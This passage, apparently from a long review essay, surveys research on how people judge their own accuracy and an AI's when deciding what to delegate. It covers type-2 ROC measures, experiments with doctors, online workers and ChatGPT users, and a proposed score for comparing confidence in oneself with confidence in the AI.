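The charts lowered people's confidence ratings and also changed what they delegated. Confidence fell mostly among people who felt that the AI's method differed from their own, and barely moved among those who saw a close match. The researchers suggest that a mismatch makes people notice parts of the task they had overlooked. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because they compared a self-selected part of the group that saw the charts with everyone who didn't.

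Such explanations may also lower confidence too much. People were already underconfident about the easier loans, and the charts made that worse. The charts improved the average, but an expert who works mostly on cases they handle well could delegate some they should have kept.

### Type-2 scores and AI advice

Most research on self-confidence and AI has measured calibration. Ma and colleagues did so, as did *Beyond Awareness* (2025), which tested in two studies whether calibrating people's confidence beforehand improves their decisions. In *Know Thyself* (2024), Taudien, Walzner and colleagues say they were the first to apply metacognitive efficiency to work with an AI. In their exploratory experiment, 51 people made decisions with AI advice, and those who were better at the task needed higher metacognitive efficiency for the advice to improve their results.

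The team-accuracy formula predicts this, because a strong performer has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that could be replaced with wrong ones. But 51 people is a small sample for a relationship between three quantities, and efficiency is one of the least reliable scores for a single person. Taking advice is also easier than delegating, because someone who has already answered can compare their answer with the AI's. A disagreement warns them that at least one answer is wrong, and delegators don't get that warning.

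Medicine may provide a larger test. *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making* describes an experiment in which 117 medical students and doctors made 150 diagnoses from CT scans and rated their confidence in them. They worked once without AI and twice with it. Jussupow planned to choose the best measure of how well each person's confidence tracked their accuracy without AI, then test whether it predicted their performance with AI. She predicted that people who scored higher would make better decisions and rely on the advice more selectively.

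The design closely matches that of *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), and the data are probably from the same experiment. In that experiment, 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees checked 50 head scans for bleeding, once without AI, once with an AI's prediction, and once with its prediction and marks on the scan. If the data are the same, each person's score without AI is based on only 50 diagnoses, too few to judge individual doctors.

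Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, and that people who rejected correct advice tended to be very uncertain. A good delegator would instead defer when unsure. In Takayanagi and colleagues' share-price experiment, people with low confidence were more willing to switch to the AI's answer, but the doctors and trainees in Gaube's study apparently held on to answers they doubted. Perhaps they found the advice hardest to check in the cases that made them unsure. Marks on the scan reduced the problem, especially for difficult cases with bleeding, which fits that explanation.

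If that is right, a high type-2 score wouldn't have helped much, because a doctor can be correctly unsure of a diagnosis and still lose points by keeping it. Testing Jussupow's prediction would therefore require measuring both how informative people's confidence is and how closely they act on it, as Koriat and Goldsmith did.

### Committing in advance to defer to the AI

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) uses people's poor self-knowledge to argue against the common recommendation that a person should oversee an AI's decisions. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least when they most need it. Someone who knows this should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If people fail to commit themselves, in his view, others may do it for them.

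The results above give his premise some support. People were about as confident on loans they usually got wrong as on loans they usually got right, and the workers were hardly less certain about the difficult photographs. Deferring on everything would also have beaten people's own choices in several of these experiments. It would have raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.0% for workers who chose freely while rating their certainty, and cut the average error on flats from €184,000 to €114,000 for agents with the charts.

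The scans fit Himmelreich's argument less well. Doctors who rejected good advice were often unsure, so they hadn't mistaken a hard case for an easy one. They still have a reason to defer more, but it differs from his. For these doctors, a rule to follow the AI whenever they feel unsure might be enough.

Full deference loses the items that people get right and the AI gets wrong. In the photograph experiment, people could label about 13 photographs in every 100 that the program got wrong. People can avoid this loss only if they can identify those photographs. Those who chose freely didn't find enough of them to make up for their mistakes. An automatic rule that let people keep only the photographs they were certain about gained half a point over the program alone, which could easily be chance. The case against full deference also weakens as the AI improves, because fewer of people's surest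 answers are worth keeping.

People can also commit to letting the program choose when their answers count. When it did, the team scored 87%, ten points more than full deference would have given. This arrangement uses what people know without relying on their judgement of their own limits. It works only if the AI's scores are a good guide to its mistakes, people are better than it on the cases it passes to them, and they keep working carefully. In the experiment, they labelled all 100 photographs without knowing which answers would count, and people who received only the difficult ones might tire or lose interest.

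Letting others impose the commitment also assumes that they know better than the decision maker where the AI is more accurate. A hospital could learn this by having doctors diagnose some scans alone and comparing their results with the AI's. If it then sent every scan to the AI, it would no longer collect those diagnoses, so it couldn't tell whether the commitment still made sense for a new scanner or a new group of patients. To check, it would have to keep giving doctors a random sample of scans to diagnose alone.

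## Measuring what people know about the AI

A doctor who decides scan by scan whether to use the hospital's AI has to compare their own chance of reading the scan correctly with the AI's. Self-knowledge helps them estimate only the first. Apart from meta-d′ and the M-ratio, the type-2 method also works when the doctor predicts whether the AI is right instead of whether they are right, so researchers can use it to measure what the doctor knows about the AI.

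### The same table for the AI's answers

Take the AI that gets 77 of 100 items right, and an invented person who says of each item, before seeing any output, whether they expect the AI to get it right:

| | Expects the AI to be right | Expects the AI to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (77) | 60 | 17 |
| AI wrong (23) | 9 | 14 |

H is now the share of the AI's right answers that the person expected to be right, which is 60 out of 77, or 0.78. F is the share of its wrong answers that they expected to be right, which is 9 out of 23, or 0.39. If the person gives graded ratings, each cut-off yields another pair of rates, and the pairs form a curve as before. The area under it is the chance that a random item the AI gets right had a higher rating than a random item it gets wrong. The area, gamma, phi and the calibration measures are all calculated the same way whoever produced the answers.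 They also have the same weaknesses, so a wider mix of easy and hard items will still tend to raise the area.

Meta-d′ and the M-ratio compare a person's confidence ratings with those of an ideal self-monitor, who bases confidence on the evidence that produced the answer. The person's evidence didn't produce the AI's answer, so their d′ doesn't limit how well they can predict whether that answer is correct. A hospital's IT manager who can't read scans has a d′ of 0, and an ideal self-monitor with that d′ would have a type-2 ROC area of 0.5. But the manager may know that the AI often fails on images from one old scanner, and so have an area of 0.7 when rating the AI's answers. A radiologist with a d′ of 2 who has never used the AI might have an area of 0.5, however well they judge their own answers.

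The M-ratio does suit an AI's ratings of its own answers, and Servajean and Servajean (2026) recommend it for this in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 make three kinds of two-way judgement about sentences, such as whether the sentiment was positive or negative, and rate their confidence in each. All the M-ratios were clearly below 1. On sentiment, the three models had similar d′ values, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's. On spotting a missing "the", GPT-5's d′ was more than double the others', but the M-ratios were too close to tell apart reliably.

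### Forecasting an answer and checking one

A person can forecast how the AI will do on an item before seeing its output, or check the output afterward. A forecast uses only the item and what the person knows about the AI, while a check can also use the AI's answer and any explanation. Someone who hands over an item to save work relies on a forecast, and is checking if they then decide whether to use the result.

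Checking is a type-1 task in which the stimuli are right and wrong answers and the checker accepts or rejects each one. If the counts in the table came from a checker, the checker's d′ would be z(0.78) − z(0.39), or about 1.05. Galvin and colleagues' objection to using this formula on H and F concerns people's judgements of their own answers. It need not apply to a checker, whose evidence about somebody else's answers could follow two normal curves. The checker can also rate how sure they are of each verdict, and an M-ratio for those ratings makes sense because the checker's own evidence produced the verdicts.

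When a task has only two possible answers, checking the AI amounts to doing the task. If the AI reports a tumour, it is right exactly when there is a tumour. A radiologist with a d′ of 2 uses the same skill to check the AI's reports as to read unread scans, and the AI's track record only affects how much evidence they should require before overruling it. Their d′ as a checker will be lower if the AI makes its mistakes on scans that they also find ambiguous. With open-ended questions, checking can be much easier than answering. For example, someone who can't solve an anagram can see at once whether a suggested word fits.

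A high area under the curve for checking is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting. The radiologist may recognize most of the AI's errors after seeing them but be unable to predict which scans will cause the next ones.

### How well people check

People are poor at checking answers to questions outside their own knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked Americans recruited online to each rate how likely 40 language model answers were to be right. Each answer appeared with its question and the model's explanation. The multiple-choice questions came from school, university and professional exams, and the short-answer questions were trivia.

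The researchers also recorded the model's own confidence, which participants didn't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | Area from the model's own confidence | Area from people's ratings |
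|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, so these checkers could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. They also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly.

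Two details may exaggerate the gap between people and models. Steyvers and colleagues' formula for the area gives no credit for ties. If they applied it literally, it lowered people's areas more than the models', because people tend to give round numbers, which produce more ties. They also chose questions so that each model's confidence was spread roughly evenly over its range. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence ran evenly from 0% to 100% would have an area of 0.83, whereas one whose confidence hardly varied would have an area near 0.5. A model's confidence may vary less on the questions that people normally ask it.

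In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. People gave higher ratings to answers that began "I am sure" than to ones that began "I am not sure". They also rated longer explanations higher, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

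Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. These ratings were better calibrated than ratings of the default explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all these questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that the model was probably wrong didn't help them because they didn't have a better answer.

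People who answer questions with an AI's help also find it hard to tell which of their answers are right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem and then rate their confidence in the answer they submitted. They got 13.0 right on average, slightly fewer than ChatGPT alone (13.7), but thought they had got 16.5. The area under the type-2 ROC curve averaged 0.62.

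In a second study, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 worked without it. The researchers offered participants money for accurately estimating their own scores. The area was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without, and both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points. The ChatGPT group got 67% of the problems right, and the other group got 49%. Since the area usually rises with accuracy, the nearly equal areas could mean that people monitored their answers slightly less well when they used ChatGPT.

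These ratings combine what people know about themselves with what they know about ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues also asked the first group about each separately, but only as total scores. After the test, participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, about four too many. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, whereas a sample of 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5. So they probably overestimated both themselves and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT by more. Before the test they had estimated ChatGPT's score at 16.5, so using it for 20 problems made their estimate less accurate.

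In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2). In the second, their confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers less well (a correlation of −0.21). Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. A questionnaire on AI knowledge, like Double's on self-knowledge, seems unable to replace a test.

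### Forecasts from experience

People start out expecting too much of an AI, and feedback corrects only part of the error. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI system or another person. They never saw the partner's answers. The researchers matched the AI and human partners for accuracy on each topic, and two-thirds of the workers learned both true scores after every set.

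Workers who never learned the scores rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average and another person only 0.8 points above. Workers who learned the scores adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and made few changes after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty. They applied it to beliefs:

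estimated score = f(perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

Here f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some noise. The researchers fitted several versions and checked how well each predicted estimates it hadn't seen. On a typical set, a version with a single ability for the AI gave the workers' estimates a probability of about 16%, compared with about 18% for a version with a separate ability for each topic and 8% for pure guessing. So workers learned that the AI was better at some topics than others. But they assumed its abilities across topics were much more closely correlated than they were, and they underestimated the differences between topics.

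For human partners, the best-fitting model assumed that workers forecast a partner's score from their own sense of which sets were hard, changing only the ability. For the AI, a model that gave it its own difficulties as well as its own abilities fitted slightly better (about 12% against 11%). This is modest evidence that people form a separate idea of what is hard for an AI. But workers estimated scores for whole sets, so the experiment can't show whether they knew which questions within a set the AI would miss.

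Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's view of how it will do on another. They collected 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks and found them regular enough for language-processing software to predict. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because it gets questions wrong that people expect it to get right.

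People can get worse results by delegating to a stronger model, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions look easy, and that people give a model only those. The stronger model makes 10 errors, 8 of them on questions that look easy. The weaker one makes 20, but only 3 on questions that look easy. The stronger model is then right on 42 of the 50 questions it receives and the weaker one on 47. If people expect a model to be right whenever a question looks easy, the area under their type-2 ROC curve is 0.33 for the stronger model and 0.72 for the weaker one. People who delegate only when they are nearly certain of the AI depend most on the questions that look easiest, so errors on those questions harm their results the most.

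The models in these experiments are now old, and people have had years to get used to their successors. Better models also make the measurement harder. If an AI is right 95% of the time, it makes only about five errors on a 100-item test, far too few to tell whether someone can predict them.

### What would count as a good forecast

Without a d′ for comparison, a researcher who finds an area of 0.60 needs another benchmark. The AI's own confidence is the obvious candidate, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment it scored well above people's ratings. But people's ratings can score higher than the AI's confidence, because people can have information about an item that the AI lacks. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the tasks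 that experts rated easier and more feasible, but the models' own confidence failed to separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

An AI can also forecast its own success before it starts, which is closer to the position of a human delegator. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The researchers used only models that don't reason before answering, or switched the reasoning off, because a reasoning model can solve the task before giving its forecast. Siedlecka and colleagues raised the same problem about people who silently solve an anagram before rating their confidence.

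Chance sets a firmer limit on forecasts. Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a model may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore describes performance on a question by its success rate. Suppose an AI succeeds 90% of the time on half the items and 64% of the time on the other half, for 77% overall. Someone who knew exactly which items were in which half would have an area of only 0.68, because whether the AI succeeds on a given item is still partly random. A researcher can estimate this limit by running the AI many times on every item and using its success rate on each to predict a fresh run. The limit doesn't apply to checkers, who can see the answer the AI gave.

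The same paper gives a reason to doubt forecasts based on how hard an item looks to a person. It describes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained to predict the model's success on mathematics and programming questions before it had written anything. The difficulty they detected was specific to the model and differed systematically from human judgements. It also varied with the settings used to generate the answer, so a person's experience of an AI may mislead them if the settings change without their knowledge.

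### Scoring the comparison

A person's ratings of their own accuracy and of the AI's can each have a high area under the type-2 ROC curve and still be useless for deciding what to delegate. Suppose someone rates their own chance of being right at 90% on sharp photographs and 50% on blurry ones, and the AI's at 95% and 55%. Both sets of ratings may separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, because blur makes photographs hard for both. But the person always rates the AI five points higher, so they delegate every photograph.

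If the aim is accuracy, the expected gain from keeping an item is the person's chance of being right minus the AI's. A measure for delegation could therefore use the difference between the two ratings and score it only on items that either the person or the AI, but not both, gets right, since who answers the other items doesn't affect accuracy. The score would be the chance that a random item only the person gets right has a higher difference than a random item only the AI gets right, with ties counting half. This is an ordinary area under an ROC curve, with these two kinds of item as the groups.

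Here are seven discordant items from an invented test:

| Item | Who gets it right | Confidence in self | Confidence in the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 2 | Person | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| 3 | Person | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| 4 | AI | 85 | 95 | −10 |
| 5 | AI | 65 | 60 | +5 |
| 6 | AI | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| 7 | AI | 75 | 90 | −15 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of an item that only the person gets right and an item that only the AI gets right. The person's confidence in themselves minus their confidence in the AI is higher for the person's item in 11 of these pairs, a score of 0.92. Each rating does worse alone, with the person's confidence in themselves ordering 7 pairs correctly (0.58) and their confidence in the AI ordering 8 (0.67).

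If the person keeps every item with a positive difference, they keep items 1, 2 and 5, and the team gets five of the seven right, compared with four if they hand over everything and three if they keep everything. Lowering the cut-off to −7 would add item 3 and raise the score to six. As with self-confidence alone, the person needs a good cut-off.

In the opening example, if the person keeps a share h of the 13 items that only they get right and a share f of the 20 that only the AI gets right, the team's score is

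77 + 13h − 20f

This holds whether or not the same items are hard for both the person and the AI, which was not guaranteed with the simpler formula based on H and F. But the estimate is less precise. With 13 and 20 items, an area of 0.73 has a 95% range of about 0.55 to 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.83 when all 100 answers are used. If the AI is right 95% of the time, there are at most five items in 100 that only the person gets right, so researchers would have to pool data from many people or use several hundred items.

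Kelly and colleagues have published data that could be used for a first test: workers' estimates of their own scores and the AI's, along with the true scores. Each of the 16 sets can count as one item to keep or hand over. The test would check whether workers estimated their own score as higher than the AI's on the sets where it really was higher.

People seem to weigh both their confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip. Before each one, participants rated each kind of confidence separately, in random order, and then chose whether to see a plan the AI had written. They were more likely to ask for the AI's plan when they were more confident in the AI and less confident in themselves. A plan for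 a camping trip isn't simply right or wrong, so these ratings can't produce an area under the type-2 ROC curve, but separate ratings would suit a task with clear answers.

People need to give their ratings before they see any of the AI's output. In a second experiment, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would see the AI's plan, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The plans didn't deserve so much trust, because the researchers had removed a key step from each, and people who used them tended not to notice the gap.

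### Overconfidence in oneself and doubt about the AI

People who underuse an AI may be overrating themselves or underrating it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to measure how much each error contributes. Online participants judged whether statements were true, and in some conditions they saw an AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true. Participants were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's probability and 72.3% with it. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

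The researchers used the condition without the AI to estimate how strong each participant's own evidence was, by checking how often statements they rated as, say, 80% likely to be true were true. They then estimated how participants combined that evidence with the AI's probability when they saw both, and compared this with the best possible combination. Giving people's own evidence its proper weight would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2. Giving the AI's probability its proper weight would have added 0.1. This analysis assumes that everyone combines the two in the same way, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

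An earlier study of radiologists, by Agarwal and other colleagues, found the opposite. The two results are easiest to compare as weights on log-odds, the logit(x) in the team-accuracy formula. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, the ideal weight is 1 for each. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8, while the radiologists gave their own 0.87 and the AI's 0.26.

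Suppose a person's own evidence gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the AI gives it 30%. The ideal combination is 50%. A fact-checker with these weights would say 66% and a radiologist 63%. Both favor their own view to a similar degree, but the fact-checker does so mainly by trusting their own evidence too much, and the radiologist by ignoring the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Feedback on their own answers would help the fact-checker, and evidence of how often the AI is right would help the radiologist.

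Overweighting one's own evidence can also distort the proposed comparison score, because it can change the order of the differences even when it leaves the area for self-knowledge unchanged. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of answering one item correctly and a 55% chance on another, while the AI's chances are 85% and 57%. Both items should go to the AI, which is ahead by 5 points on the first and 2 on the second. With a weight of 1.6 on their own evidence, the person would state 90% and 58%. They would then favour themselves on both items, and more strongly on the first, where keeping the item lowers accuracy more. Researchers should therefore use a separate sample of answers to correct both ratings for bias before subtracting.

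If people can see the AI's confidence on each item, they don't have to predict for themselves whether it will be right. But Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, warn that people often trust a confident AI more even when it is wrong. They argue that measuring how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones would help people decide how far to trust it. Li and Steyvers calculated one such measure, the area under the type-2 ROC curve, for 102 versions of openly available language models on five tests, and found that it varied widely. On a reading test, the area correlated with accuracy at 0.84, so more accurate models usually had more informative confidence, with exceptions in both directions.

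Showing people an AI's probability, even a well-calibrated one, may add little once a program has used it to divide the items between the AI and people. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement let the AI decide the statements on which its confidence was fairly high and left the rest to people, who saw its probability. This arrangement scored 74.9%, and a similar one that hid the probability scored 74.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
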